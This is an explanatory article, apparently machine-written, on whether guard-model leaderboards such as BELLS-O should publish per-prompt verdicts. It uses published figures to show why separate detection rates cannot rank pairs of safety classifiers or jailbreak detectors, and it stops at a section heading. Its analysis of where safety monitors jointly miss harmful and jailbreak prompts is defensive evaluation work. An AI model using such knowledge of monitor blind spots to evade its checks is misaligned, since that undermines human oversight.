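# Should guard-model leaderboards release the data buyers need to compare combinations?

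## Guard models, their leaderboards and what those publish

A guard model is a model or service that judges whether a prompt to an AI system, or the system's answer, is harmful. It is also called a guardrail, supervisor or supervision system. Companies add guard models to chatbots and other products built on large language models. Since 2024, several groups have published leaderboards that score guard models on the same sets of test prompts.

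A buyer here is anyone who chooses guard models for a deployed system, whether or not the models cost money. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) presents a leaderboard with IBM's Granite Guardian 3.3 and PolyGuard-Qwen near the top. Granite Guardian flags 93.1% of harmful prompts and PolyGuard-Qwen flags 92.9%, and each wrongly flags 0.3% of harmless prompts. A buyer who sees these scores wants to know whether to run both models. Adding the second may be worth the extra delay and cost if it catches harmful prompts that the first misses, but not if both miss the same ones. The two averages are compatible with either case.

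### What guard models do and how buyers combine them

Some guard models are small classifiers trained for this one job, such as Meta's Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma or the two above. Others are general language models, such as GPT or Claude, prompted to judge whether a text is harmful. The wording of the instruction can change their accuracy considerably. Waibl and colleagues tried three instructions on four general models. When they replaced a one-line instruction with a longer one, the share of prompts classified correctly rose from 74.5% to 84.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 but fell from 93.9% to 86.1% for GPT-5.2. A score for a guard model of this kind therefore reflects both the model and its instruction.

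In 2025 the general models looked clearly better. In *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (2025), Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn found that GPT-4, asked simply whether content was harmful, outscored all five specialised products in their ranking. The 2026 results are more mixed. On direct harmful requests, Waibl and colleagues found no significant difference in detection between the best systems of each type, and the small classifiers were about five times faster at the median. On jailbreaks (prompts that disguise a request to get it past a safety measure), the dedicated detectors wrongly flagged a median of 50.4% of harmless prompts in the same disguises, against 14.2% for the general models. The two types seem to make different errors, so pairing one of each is a natural idea.

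A buyer can place a guard model on either side of the main model. An input filter reads the user's prompt and, if it blocks the prompt early, saves the cost of running the main model. An output filter reads the answer and can catch a harmful reply to an innocent-looking request. Artificial Analysis notes in *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* (2026) that some products screen only one side, and that a single guard model can score prompt and answer in one call. It also notes that input checks can often run alongside the main model, whereas output checks may force the product to hold back text until the filter has read it.

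A combination is two or more guard models that run together under a stated rule. The simplest rule is to block a prompt when any member flags it. A harmful prompt then gets through only if every member fails to flag it, which is a joint miss. The drawbacks are that any member's false alarm blocks a harmless prompt, and that the user gets no answer until every member has cleared the prompt. With three or more guard models, a buyer can instead block when most of them flag the prompt. A single false alarm then no longer blocks a harmless prompt, but a harmful prompt that only one member flags gets through.

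The other usual arrangement is a cascade, in which a fast guard model classifies the clear cases and passes the doubtful ones to a slower model. On the BELLS-O timings, Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B takes 0.19 seconds per prompt and the general model gpt-oss-120b takes 0.72. If the first passes on one prompt in ten, the average delay is 0.19 + 0.1 × 0.72, or about 0.26 seconds. Running both in sequence on every prompt would take 0.91 seconds. The 0.19 excludes network time, so a real deployment would be somewhat slower. A cascade can also miss some harmful prompts that the second model would have caught, because that model never checks prompts the first has confidently classified as safe.

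### From labelled prompts to averaged rates

A leaderboard's maintainer is the person or organization that builds it, runs its tests and decides what to publish. The maintainer collects test prompts and labels each one harmful or harmless. A program then sends every prompt to every guard model and converts each reply into a verdict of harmful or harmless. The verdicts form a verdict table, with one row per prompt and one column per guard model. Here is an invented example.

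| Prompt | Label | Guard A | Guard B | Guard C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | harmful | flags | flags | flags |
| 2 | harmful | flags | flags | passes |
| 3 | harmful | flags | passes | passes |
| 4 | harmful | passes | passes | flags |
| 5 | harmless | passes | passes | passes |
| 6 | harmless | passes | flags | passes |

The detection rate is the share of harmful prompts that a guard model or combination flags. It is 3 of 4 for A, and 2 of 4 for B and for C. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless prompts flagged, which is 1 of 2 for B and zero for A and C. A and B have one joint miss, prompt 4, which neither flags. If all three run together and one flag is enough to block a prompt, they block all four harmful prompts and also prompt 6, which is harmless. If blocking takes a majority, they block only prompts 1 and 2, and neither harmless prompt. A leaderboard normally publishes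 only the column averages, without the rows for individual prompts.

Several boards report F1 in place of the two rates. F1 is the harmonic mean of the detection rate *R*, which statisticians call recall, and the precision *P*, the share of flagged prompts that really are harmful:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Guard A has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.75, which gives an F1 of 0.86. Guard B has a precision of 0.67 and a recall of 0.5, which gives an F1 of 0.57. Precision depends on how many harmless prompts the test contains, so an F1 from one dataset does not apply to another with a different mix of harmful and harmless prompts.

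Converting replies into verdicts takes judgement. Qwen3Guard has a middle label, "Controversial", which Waibl and colleagues count as harmful. On that basis, the 8B version detects 94.9% of harmful input prompts; if they counted the label as harmless, the figure would be 82.3%. Some replies contain no verdict. One general model, gpt-oss-20b, gave no readable answer for 19.7% of the input prompts, mostly because it wrote a refusal instead of the label, and its published rate covers only the rest. This matters little for a single model's score, but anyone combining models has to decide whether a missing verdict should block a prompt or let it through.

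The size of the test also limits how precise the averages are. The input test has 300 harmless prompts, so a guard model that flags none of them could still have an actual false-positive rate of up to 1.3%, according to the 95% intervals that Waibl and colleagues report.

Every run produces per-prompt rows at some point. According to *BELLS-O (BELLS Operational)*, the documentation for software developed by the French non-profit CeSIA (Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA), the evaluator saves one file per prompt, containing the guard model's raw reply, the delay, the verdict, the correct label and whether the verdict matches the label. A maintainer who has finished a run like this already has a verdict table on disk, spread across small files.

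### What a maintainer could release

A leaderboard can release anything from a few averages to the whole test. The sizes below are calculated for the BELLS-O input test, which covers 24 guard models, 1,100 harmful prompts and 300 harmless ones.

1. Overall rates. A detection rate and a false-positive rate for each guard model make 48 numbers. They describe each system on its own.

2. Rates by harm category. With eleven categories there are 264 detection rates. A buyer can see whether two guard models are weak in different places, and some categories are hard for nearly everyone: average detection across the 24 systems ran from 65.7% for "Integrity & Quality" (plagiarism, credential fraud, spam) to 90.6% for harm to minors. Each category has only 100 prompts, so a single rate can be off by about nine points either way. Overlap inside a category stays hidden.

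3. Discordant counts. For two guard models, these are the number of prompts the first flags and the second misses, and the reverse. Twenty-four systems make 276 pairs and so 552 counts on harmful prompts, with as many again on harmless ones. Joint misses follow by subtraction: take the prompts that A misses and remove those that B flags. In the invented table A misses one and B rescues none, which leaves one joint miss. Waibl and colleagues print such counts for ten pairs of leading systems on each content-moderation test. Counts for pairs do not in general settle what three guard models do together.

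4. The verdict table. This is 24 × 1,400, or 33,600 verdicts. From it anyone can compute how any group of the tested systems would have done on these prompts under any voting rule. The rows can carry arbitrary numbers in place of the prompts' text.

5. Raw confidence scores. Many guard models produce a number first, and a threshold converts it into a verdict. With the numbers a buyer can try other thresholds, or simulate a cascade, which needs some measure of doubt. The column would have gaps. As the comparison of moderation methods in *CircleGuardBench* sets out, Llama Guard gives probabilities for safe and unsafe, and OpenAI's and Google's moderation services give one per harm category. A general model that answers with a single digit gives nothing of the kind unless the maintainer also records the probabilities behind its answer.

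6. The prompts themselves. A buyer who has them can check the labels, rerun the test and add a guard model that the maintainer left out. They are also the one item on this list that consists of harmful text, and a maintainer can withhold them while releasing everything above.

Maintainers do not release the items on this list in order. Artificial Analysis, for example, tests on three public datasets, so anyone can see its prompts, but its article reports only averages.

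### How BELLS-O works

BELLS-O covers 33 systems from 17 developers, which Waibl and colleagues believe makes it the widest head-to-head test of guard models so far. (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia's earlier *BELLS-O* abstract, for the 2026 ICML conference, covers 28 systems.) The current version reports detection rate, false-positive rate, latency (the delay per judgement) and cost. The argument for showing all four is that two guard models might appear next to each other in an accuracy table without being interchangeable for a buyer. For example, one might have a 95% detection rate, cost a dollar per call and take three seconds, while the other has a 90% detection rate, costs a tenth of a cent and takes 100 milliseconds.

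The team built four datasets. The input set has 100 prompts in each of eleven harm categories plus the 300 harmless ones. For most categories, the team wrote 30% of the harmful prompts, took 40% from existing collections and had a language model generate the rest. The output set has 1,300 pairs of prompts and answers, with the answers written by a language model. The third set has 6,406 prompts, made by applying 13 jailbreak techniques to 720 of the input prompts. The fourth has 9,069 prompts, made from eleven base requests with an attack-composing tool called BET. The team also tests guard models on four public collections of jailbreaks and prompt injections (text meant to override a model's instructions).

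A verdict table for BET would give a buyer much less information than its row count suggests, because variants of one request tend to pass or fail together. Waibl and colleagues put the resulting "design effect" at about 53. By that figure, BET's 8,233 harmful prompts carry roughly the statistical weight of 155 independent ones.

In the first run, a small Mistral model scored about 97%, well ahead of every other system. The team was suspicious because another Mistral model had generated the synthetic prompts, so they had a different model paraphrase all 380 of them. The Mistral model's score dropped to 94%, and no other system's score changed much. Waibl and colleagues take this as a sign that a guard model can pick up the style of a related model. They acknowledge that they cannot tell from their checks whether paraphrasing removed the traces of that style or only weakened them.

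For comparing combinations, it may matter more that not every system was tested on every dataset. Waibl and colleagues ran each specialised product only on its main task, so most content filters were not tested on the jailbreak sets, and four of the five dedicated jailbreak detectors were not tested on the content-moderation sets. According to the result tables, ten of the 33 systems were tested on both. A buyer who wants to pair a content filter with a jailbreak detector, an ordinary combination, would usually find no test items that both products had been run on, even if CeSIA released every verdict it holds. The maintainer would have to run more tests first.

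Waibl and colleagues list as public the software framework, an interactive leaderboard and the four datasets, which are under gated access (the maintainer must approve each applicant). They also mention result files from the jailbreak runs but don't say whether outsiders can get them, so it is unclear whether CeSIA's own prompt-by-prompt verdicts are available. Someone with access to the datasets can use the software to produce new verdicts. CeSIA supplies ready-made connections to about 30 guard models, under a licence that covers noncommercial use.

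The leaderboard shows the four measures and accuracy by category. By default it ranks systems on an equal-weight mix of the four, and visitors can change the weights. This is somewhat inconsistent with the paper, which criticises a competing board for combining several measures into one score.

### What the other boards publish

CeSIA's earlier board, BELLS, dates from 2025 and accompanies a paper by Mariaccia and colleagues, who derived more than 5,000 jailbreak versions from 990 prompts. CeSIA's *BELLS Leaderboard* gives rates by system, harm category, jailbreak type and severity, with intervals for the main figures. CeSIA's *BELLS* landing page also describes a "playground" for exploring the dataset and seeing how the systems perform on different types of prompts. Of the boards compared here, BELLS seems to come closest to showing results for each prompt, though browsing examples is much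 less useful for calculations than having a table of results.

The earlier board also shows how hard it is for outsiders to check averages. It gives one product 79.9% detection on jailbreak prompts and 0.2% on direct ones, while the paper has the same two numbers under the opposite headings. The board is almost certainly right and the paper's column headings swapped, because the paper's own breakdown by category, which uses direct prompts, has that product at or near zero throughout. Readers can work this out only because the paper includes that second table and the product's two scores are so far apart; GPT-4's scores, 86.8% and 86.6%, are too close for anyone to notice a swap.

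GuardBench, which Elias Bassani and Ignacio Sanchez published in 2024, combines 40 safety datasets and reports neither cost nor latency. White Circle, a company that sells guard models, released CircleGuardBench alongside two of its own models. The benchmark's main score multiplies several F1 scores and penalizes slowness, so a perfectly accurate but very slow system gets at most 0.7. Guardrails AI's *AI Guardrails Index* covers six categories, including content moderation, jailbreaks and leaks of personal data, and names a best model in each.

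Mozilla.ai's any-guardrail registry differs in that it collects scores from elsewhere as well as measuring its own. *Benchmarks & Model Cards* explains that every score carries its source and a description of how it was obtained: dataset version, label mapping, metric, threshold and test software. The registry compares two scores only when all of these match. It also has a flag for contamination, which means that test prompts reached a model's training or tuning and its score overstates its ability. The documentation's example is a guard model whose developer trained it on the dataset used to test it.

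| Board | Date | Run by | Stated funding | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BELLS | 2025 | CeSIA | None on the board | Rates by system, harm category, jailbreak type and severity; prompt playground |
| BELLS-O | 2026 | CeSIA, with the research programme SPAR | Grant from the UK AI Security Institute | Rates with intervals, rates by category, latency, cost; counts for some pairs; software; gated datasets |
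| GuardBench | 2024 | Bassani and Sanchez | None on the board | F1 per guard model on six test sets in five languages |
| CircleGuardBench | 2025 | White Circle, a vendor | None besides the vendor | Composite of accuracy and speed; 17 harm categories |
| AI Guardrails Index | 2025 | Guardrails AI, a vendor | None besides the vendor | Best model in six categories; F1 against latency; PDF report |
| Guardrail benchmark | 2026 | Artificial Analysis | "In partnership with NVIDIA" | F1, recall, share of safe prompts allowed, latency; instructions given to the models |
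| any-guardrail registry | Undated | Mozilla.ai | None in the documentation | Collected and measured scores with their source, as a JSON file |

Three of the seven have a guard-model developer as maintainer or partner, which should affect how much weight a buyer gives to their rankings. White Circle announced that its two models beat the competitors it names on all key metrics. Waibl and colleagues note that Guardrails AI's own products lead most of the categories in its index. Artificial Analysis states that its analysis was independent, and it discloses every instruction it gave the models, but NVIDIA's guard models are among those it tested. None of this shows that the numbers are wrong. An outsider who doubts them can rerun Artificial Analysis' 7,232-prompt test because the datasets are public, but can check very little from the averages alone.

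## Why separate scores cannot rank combinations

On the BELLS-O input test, Granite Guardian misses 6.9% of harmful prompts and PolyGuard-Qwen misses 7.1%. If a buyer runs both and blocks a prompt when either one flags it, the pair could miss anywhere from 0% to 6.9% of harmful prompts.

### What two miss rates allow

Write *p*₁ and *p*₂ for the two miss rates, each of them one minus the detection rate. The joint miss rate cannot be higher than the smaller of the two, because every joint miss is also a miss for each member. If both members are weak, there is a floor as well. Suppose A misses 80% of the prompts and B misses 50%. A catches only 20%, so at most 20 points of B's misses can fall on prompts that A catches, and the other 30 points must be joint misses. In general:

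max(0, *p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1) ≤ joint miss rate ≤ min(*p*₁, *p*₂)

For two accurate guard models, the lowest possible share of cases that both miss is zero. It rises above zero only when their separate miss rates add up to more than 100%. ShieldGemma-2B (81.7% missed) and Microsoft's analyze-text service (47.1%), for example, must both miss at least 28.8%. Granite Guardian and PolyGuard-Qwen could have a combined detection rate anywhere from 93.1% to 100%. A pair that includes the top-ranked system, Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, has a slightly better worst case (94.9%) and the same best case. Buyers therefore cannot tell from the separate scores whether two lower-ranked systems would make the better pair.

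One more number fixes the joint miss rate exactly. Record each miss as 1 and each catch as 0, so that each guard model has a column of ones and zeros whose average is its miss rate. Multiply the two columns row by row. The product is 1 only where both members miss, so its average is the joint miss rate. That average equals *p*₁*p*₂ plus the covariance of the two columns, and the covariance is their correlation *r* times their standard deviations. A column of ones and zeros with average *p* has a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)), which gives:

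joint miss rate = *p*₁*p*₂ + *r*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) use this identity in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* to analyse stacks of jailbreak defences. They point out that multiplying the miss rates is the special case *r* = 0, in which a miss by one member does not change the chance of a miss by the other. They also cite practical advice to stack defences because different defences are supposed to make uncorrelated mistakes.

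Even a modest correlation between two members' misses makes the multiplied estimate far too low. If both members miss 7%, multiplying gives a joint miss rate of 0.49%, or about 5 prompts in 1,100. Each 0.1 of correlation adds another 0.65 points, or 7 prompts, so at *r* = 0.1 the pair misses more than twice as many prompts as predicted. The joint miss rate cannot go below zero, so *r* cannot go below about −0.08 here, and the multiplied estimate is close to the best result the pair could have.

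The correlation *r* also has a ceiling below 1 when the miss rates differ, because the weaker guard must miss some cases that the other catches. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026), a study of safety checks on AI agents' actions, gives this ceiling as √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₂) / (*p*₂(1 − *p*₁))), where *p*₁ is the smaller miss rate and *p*₂ the larger. Two pairs with the same *r* can therefore be at different distances from complete overlap, so a buyer is better off comparing joint miss rates directly.

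The identity assumes that both members judge the same text. Alotaibi and Ahmed warn that it fails when one member rewrites the prompt before the next one receives it. Ordinary guard models only judge text, so this is mostly a problem for other kinds of defence. But an input filter and an output filter receive different texts, so counting their joint misses requires matching the rows by request. On BELLS-O, that should be possible for 1,000 harmful requests, since each item in the output set corresponds to one in the input set.

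### False positives

Write *f*₁ and *f*₂ for the two false-positive rates. Under the same blocking rule, the pair's rate is their sum minus the share of harmless prompts that both flag, so it must lie within these limits:

max(*f*₁, *f*₂) ≤ pair's false-positive rate ≤ min(1, *f*₁ + *f*₂)

The exact version uses the identity again, with *s* for the correlation of the two members' false alarms:

pair's false-positive rate = *f*₁ + *f*₂ − *f*₁*f*₂ − *s*√(*f*₁(1 − *f*₁)*f*₂(1 − *f*₂))

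For false alarms, a high correlation helps the buyer, because two guards that wrongly flag the same prompt block only one prompt between them. When both false-alarm rates are small, their sum is usually close to the pair's rate and never below it. When one rate is large, it mostly determines the pair's rate. Lakera Guard flagged 20.3% of the harmless input prompts, so any pair containing it would have blocked at least a fifth of them, however low the other guard's rate.

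This arithmetic does not carry over to every kind of layered system. Alotaibi and Ahmed estimated a false-refusal rate of 60% for a seven-layer stack from each layer measured alone, but the assembled stack's rate was 83%. Some of its layers change the prompt or the way the main model answers, so this is not a fair test of the formula for filters that only judge. A buyer whose stack includes layers that make such changes would have to test the whole stack.

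### Ten pairs from BELLS-O

Waibl and colleagues use their discordant counts for all ten pairs of the five best detectors to test whether one system is better than another. They do not report the joint misses.

Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B missed 56 of the 1,100 harmful input prompts. According to the discordant counts, gpt-oss-120b flagged 23 of those 56, so both models missed the other 33. Qwen3Guard flagged 40 prompts that gpt-oss-120b missed, so gpt-oss-120b missed 33 + 40 = 73 in total. If the misses were independent, both models would have missed about 4 of the same prompts (56 × 73 / 1,100) instead of 33.

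The table repeats this calculation for all ten pairs. Its values are approximate because the published detection rates are averages of five runs, while the discordant counts come from the first run alone. Qwen3Guard's rate showed no visible variation between runs, so the other systems' misses are calculated from its 56 misses. Using the averaged rate for gpt-oss-120b or ministral-3b instead would change those two systems' joint misses from 23 to 22 or 24.

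| Pair | Joint misses of 1,100 | Predicted by multiplying | Correlation of misses | Pair's detection rate | Pair's false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b + ministral-3b | 23 | 5 | 0.26 | 97.9% | 1.7–2.0% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B + ministral-3b | 31 | 4 | 0.44 | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| ministral-3b + PolyGuard-Qwen | 32 | 5 | 0.37 | 97.1% | 1.7–2.0% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B + gpt-oss-120b | 33 | 4 | 0.49 | 97.0% | 0.3% |
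| Granite Guardian + ministral-3b | 35 | 5 | 0.42 | 96.8% | 1.7–2.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b + Granite Guardian | 42 | 5 | 0.53 | 96.2% | 0.3–0.7% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B + PolyGuard-Qwen | 44 | 4 | 0.64 | 96.0% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B + Granite Guardian | 47 | 4 | 0.70 | 95.7% | 0.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b + PolyGuard-Qwen | 48 | 5 | 0.61 | 95.6% | 0.3–0.7% |
| Granite Guardian + PolyGuard-Qwen | 54 | 5 | 0.68 | 95.1% | 0.3–0.7% |

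Multiplying the separate miss rates understates the joint misses by a factor of about 4 to 12. It also ranks the pairs incorrectly. The best pair for detection does not include Qwen3Guard, the top-ranked system, but multiplication puts the four pairs that contain it in the first four places, with Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-120b first.

On these prompts, adding PolyGuard-Qwen to Granite Guardian catches 22 of the 76 prompts that Granite Guardian misses and raises detection to 95.1%. Qwen3Guard detects 94.9% on its own, with no false positives in the test. A buyer using Granite Guardian could therefore improve detection about as much by switching to Qwen3Guard as by adding PolyGuard-Qwen, while running one model instead of two.

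The significance tests don't show how often two models disagree. They find no significant difference between Granite Guardian and PolyGuard-Qwen, or between gpt-oss-120b and ministral-3b, so both pairs are ties on a leaderboard. But Granite Guardian and PolyGuard-Qwen disagree on only 46 harmful prompts (24 one way and 22 the other), while gpt-oss-120b and ministral-3b disagree on 104 (54 and 50). The second pair has quite different weaknesses, which is what a buyer combining two models is looking for.

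The ten pairs also provide a small test of whether it helps to pair a specialised classifier with a general model. The three pairs of specialised classifiers jointly miss 44 to 54 prompts. The six mixed pairs miss 31 to 48, which is better on the whole, though gpt-oss-120b with PolyGuard-Qwen does slightly worse than Qwen3Guard with Granite Guardian. The best pair consists of two general models. Most of the benefit seems to come from ministral-3b, which is in four of the five best pairs.

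However, Ministral-3b wrongly flagged about five of the 300 harmless prompts, and gpt-oss-120b about one. The pair's false-positive rate is therefore 1.7% to 2.0%, depending on whether the prompt gpt-oss-120b flagged is among Ministral-3b's five. The rate for Qwen3Guard with gpt-oss-120b stays at about 0.3%, because Qwen3Guard flagged none of the harmless prompts.

Whether catching ten more of 1,100 harmful prompts justifies the extra false alarms depends on the traffic. If one prompt in a thousand is harmful and the test rates hold exactly, then over a million prompts, gpt-oss-120b with ministral-3b would stop about 9 more harmful prompts than Qwen3Guard with gpt-oss-120b, but would wrongly block roughly 13,000 to 17,000 more harmless ones. Most operators of consumer products would presumably reject that trade, though the operator of a service with very few users and very serious risks might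 accept it.

### Do category rates help?

Published detection rates by harm category allow a better guess than overall rates do at how often two guard models miss the same examples. If both models do badly on hate speech, they probably miss some of the same hate speech. A buyer can multiply the two models' miss rates within each of the eleven categories and add up the results.

For the ten pairs, this gives between 6 and 10 joint misses, while the table shows 23 to 54. It still understates joint misses by a factor of about four to six because most of the overlap lies within categories. The two members of a pair miss the same hate-speech prompts, which is more than missing hate speech equally often.

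Category rates predict the order much better, however. The correlation between the predicted and actual rankings is 0.78 with category rates and only 0.13 with overall rates, where 1 means the order is identical. The category method puts Qwen3Guard with ministral-3b first and the actual winner second. This is encouraging for boards that publish only category rates, but the evidence is limited because all ten pairs come from the same five systems. The ranking also doesn't show how many prompts would get through.

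### The same problem with other safety checks

Yang measured overlap of this kind on 1,119 proposed actions by AI agents, such as deleting a database. The checks were a list of 174 pattern-matching rules and four language models acting as judges. Nobody adapted the actions to evade the checks. Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the actions that should have been blocked. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same action 1.1% of the time, but both missed 5.2% of the actions, or 29 of 560.

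Multiplying the miss rates worked much better when one of the judges was paired with the rules. The rules missed 13.4% and the judge 10.5%, which predicts a joint miss rate of 1.4%, and the measured rate was 1.3%. A list of patterns and a language model apparently fail for different reasons. Yang found no correlation but cautions that the data do not establish independence. Still, a buyer cannot apply a standard correction to the multiplied figure, because the right correction is large for some pairs and close to zero for others.

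The study also tested whether a check's own score predicts what it adds to a group of three judges. When a referral to a human counts as a miss, the rules alone missed 13.9% of the dangerous actions and a fourth judge missed 13.3% on average. Summed over the four possible groups of three judges, the rules caught 86 actions that the group had let through, while the fourth judge caught 22. An extra set of rules for cloud services then cut the rules' own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, which a leaderboard of single checks would have recorded as a clear improvement. But the combined systems caught nothing more, because the judges had already caught the actions that the extra rules added.

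### What counts for pairs leave out

A buyer with discordant counts for every pair could choose the best pair under the "any flag blocks" rule. For larger groups, the counts often give only a range. For example, Qwen3Guard misses 56 prompts, gpt-oss-120b misses 73 and ministral-3b misses 77. Qwen3Guard shares 33 of its misses with gpt-oss-120b and 31 with ministral-3b, while gpt-oss-120b and ministral-3b share 23. The number of prompts that all three miss is therefore between 8 and 23. It can't exceed the smallest overlap, 23, and it must be at least 8 because the two overlaps with Qwen3Guard add up to 64, which is 8 more than its 56 misses.

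Adding Qwen3Guard to the other two removes none of the remaining misses if the number is 23, and two-thirds of them if it is 8. Yang's judges were closer to the first case. The best pair from one vendor jointly missed 29 actions, and adding a third judge from that vendor reduced this only to 26.

Majority voting is even harder to assess. Under that rule, a harmful prompt gets through when at least two of the three members miss it. Adding the three pair counts gives 33 + 31 + 23 = 87, but this triple-counts any prompt that all three miss. If all three miss *t* prompts, the majority vote misses 87 − 2*t*, which could be anywhere from 41 to 71. Qwen3Guard, the best member, misses 56 alone. So even complete data on these pairs are not enough to tell whether a vote among the three would detect more harmful prompts than Qwen3Guard does.

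Some evidence from a related task suggests that combining guard models may bring no improvement. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) tested three combinations of language models from different families on detecting false statements in chatbot answers. None beat the best single model on any measure, possibly because the models' errors were correlated, as the paper suggests. Detecting harmful prompts is a different task, but anyone with a table of guard-model verdicts could compute how combinations perform on it.

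The counts are also not enough to establish whether one pair is really better than another. A statistical test depends on how many prompts each pair catches that the other misses. For example, gpt-oss-120b paired with ministral-3b misses 23 prompts, and gpt-oss-120b paired with Qwen3Guard misses 33. The first pair catches 33 − *t* prompts that the second misses, and the second catches 23 − *t* that the first misses, where *t* is the number both pairs miss and can't be worked out from the counts.

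If *t* is 23, the split is 10 to 0. Under McNemar's test, which Waibl and colleagues use for single systems, two equally good pairs would produce a split this uneven with a probability of 0.002. If *t* is 8, the split is 25 to 15 and the probability is about 0.15, which is weak evidence of a difference. The published counts are consistent with both values of *t*. Comparing ten pairs with each other also takes 45 tests, so a strict correction for multiple tests would require a probability of about 0.001, and even the 10-to-0 split would not meet that threshold.

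Every count also depends on the rule for turning replies into verdicts. If a buyer lets through the prompts that Qwen3Guard labels "Controversial", the guard's misses rise from 56 to about 195, and the printed counts for the four pairs that include it no longer apply. Yang had a similar problem with judges that could refer an action to a human. One judge's miss rate was 1.4% when referrals counted as catches and 9.8% when they counted as misses, and the choice reversed five of the study's conclusions. A buyer would need the original labels to redo the count.

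### How much the test can settle

A full verdict table would remove the gaps in the pair counts, but the limited number of prompts would still leave uncertainty. The first of the ten pairs has 23 joint misses in 1,100 prompts, which gives a 95% interval of 1.4% to 3.1% for its underlying joint miss rate. The fourth has 33, which gives an interval of 2.1% to 4.2%, so the two overlap considerably.

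The large number of candidates also makes comparison harder. The 24 systems on the input test form 276 pairs and 2,024 groups of three. Waibl and colleagues limited their tests to the five leading systems partly for this reason. If they had compared all 24 with each other, a difference would have needed a p-value below about 0.0002 to count as significant, and gaps of one or two points on a test of this size rarely meet that threshold. A buyer comparing all 276 pairs with each other would need 37,950 comparisons.

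Picking the pair with the best score also tends to overstate how good that pair is. If every pair would miss exactly 3% of prompts in the long run, or 33 in 1,100, the random choice of test prompts would still move each pair's count by about 6 in either direction. If the pairs' results were also unrelated to each other, the best of ten would typically show 24 or 25 misses and the best of 276 about 18. A buyer who searched all 276 would find a pair that seemed almost twice as good as the average, but that advantage would disappear in use.

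Real pairs share members and face the same prompts, so their luck is partly shared and the bias is smaller than this. Some bias remains, however, and it affects how to interpret the 23 misses by the best of the ten pairs. The usual remedy is to choose the pair on one half of the prompts and measure it on the other. That requires verdicts for individual prompts and leaves only 550 harmful prompts for the measurement.

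The test has fewer harmless prompts, and false positives are rarer than misses. Qwen3Guard had no false positives, but that result is still consistent with a rate of 1.3%, or 13,000 wrongly blocked prompts per million harmless ones. For a pair with a few false positives, such as gpt-oss-120b with ministral-3b, the interval runs from 0.7% to about 4.3%. A verdict table would not help much here, because when one member has one false positive and the other has five, the correlation between their false positives depends entirely on one prompt. To show that a pair's false-positive rate is below 0.1%, a buyer would need to test more than 3,000 harmless prompts with no false positives.

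The jailbreak sets are larger, but much of their size is repetition. BET has about 820 variants of each of its ten harmful requests. If two guard models share a weakness on one of the ten topics, that weakness can produce hundreds of joint misses, and a correlation computed from those rows would mostly reflect how the models handle ten requests. Waibl and colleagues give no interval for BET's false-positive rate because every harmless prompt in the set contains the same sentence.

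The team's own jailbreak set is much better in this respect. Its 5,507 harmful prompts come from 620 base prompts, which makes them equivalent to about 3,100 independent prompts. When the team accounted for the shared base prompts, two of the ten comparisons among the leading jailbreak detectors were no longer statistically significant.

### Delay and cost

Average delays have the same problem as miss rates when two members run in parallel. The user waits for whichever member is slower on each prompt, so the average wait is between the larger of the two averages and their sum. Gpt-oss-120b takes 0.72 seconds on average and ministral-3b takes 0.43, so together they average between 0.72 and 1.15 seconds. The average will be close to 0.72 if gpt-oss-120b is nearly always slower, and higher if each member has occasional long delays on different prompts. To find out, a buyer needs each member's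 delay on each prompt, preferably measured on the buyer's own servers.

When the two members run in sequence, their delays add up, so this pair takes 1.15 seconds on a prompt that both pass. The system can skip the second member whenever the first flags the prompt, without changing which prompts get blocked. This saves little time if most traffic is harmless. If the first member flags 1% of prompts, the second still has to check the other 99%.

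The cost of running two models in parallel is the sum of their separate costs, with the same small saving if they run in sequence. In the BELLS-O figures, gpt-oss-120b costs $0.064 per 1,000 prompts and ministral-3b costs $0.029, so the pair costs $0.093. Qwen3Guard with gpt-oss-120b costs $0.193 if Qwen3Guard runs on a rented processor that handles one prompt at a time. With large batches, Qwen3Guard's share falls from $0.129 to $0.004 and the pair costs $0.068, though each prompt must wait for its batch. Which pair is cheaper therefore depends on how busy the buyer's system is.

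## The case for publishing every verdict

Ryan Burnell and colleagues argued in *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (*Science*, 2023) that evaluators should routinely publish the result on every test item. They objected that averages hide where a system fails, and that other researchers cannot check or reanalyse unpublished results. They were writing about AI evaluation in general, but a buyer comparing combinations of guard models has the same problem.

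A few projects already work this way. Stanford's HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), which began in 2022, publishes its prompts and the models' raw answers alongside the scores. Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, released results for each question on its Open LLM Leaderboard. The EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers who study evaluation practice, runs Every Eval Ever, a common file format and shared collection for results that can include individual items as well as scores. For guard models, a common format would help most where several boards use the same prompts, because joint misses can only be counted on shared prompts.

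### Repeating a test that someone has already run

The simplest argument for release is that it saves work, because a buyer who can't see the verdict table has to produce it again.

At the prices Waibl and colleagues report, running the 1,400 input prompts through all five of the best detectors would cost about 65 cents. The main obstacles are access and labour. The buyer needs the test prompts, a rented processor for the models that run locally and an account with each company that sells the others. CeSIA grants access to its datasets for a stated research purpose, under a licence that rules out commercial use, so a company choosing a filter for its product may not qualify. Some vendors' free tiers allow too few requests to run the full test once, and Waibl and colleagues could not reach two commercial guard models.

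Some verdicts are impossible to reproduce. xAI withdrew Grok 4.1 Fast before the team could include it in the repeated runs. Lakera Guard's false-positive rate on the input test rose from 16.0% to 20.3% between two runs about six months apart, most likely because Lakera updated the product. Nobody outside the company can now test the earlier version.

However, this argument is stronger for researchers than for buyers. Researchers studying how guard models change over time need the old verdicts, but a buyer can't purchase the old version of Lakera Guard and would have to test the current one anyway.

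### What researchers have done with stored answers

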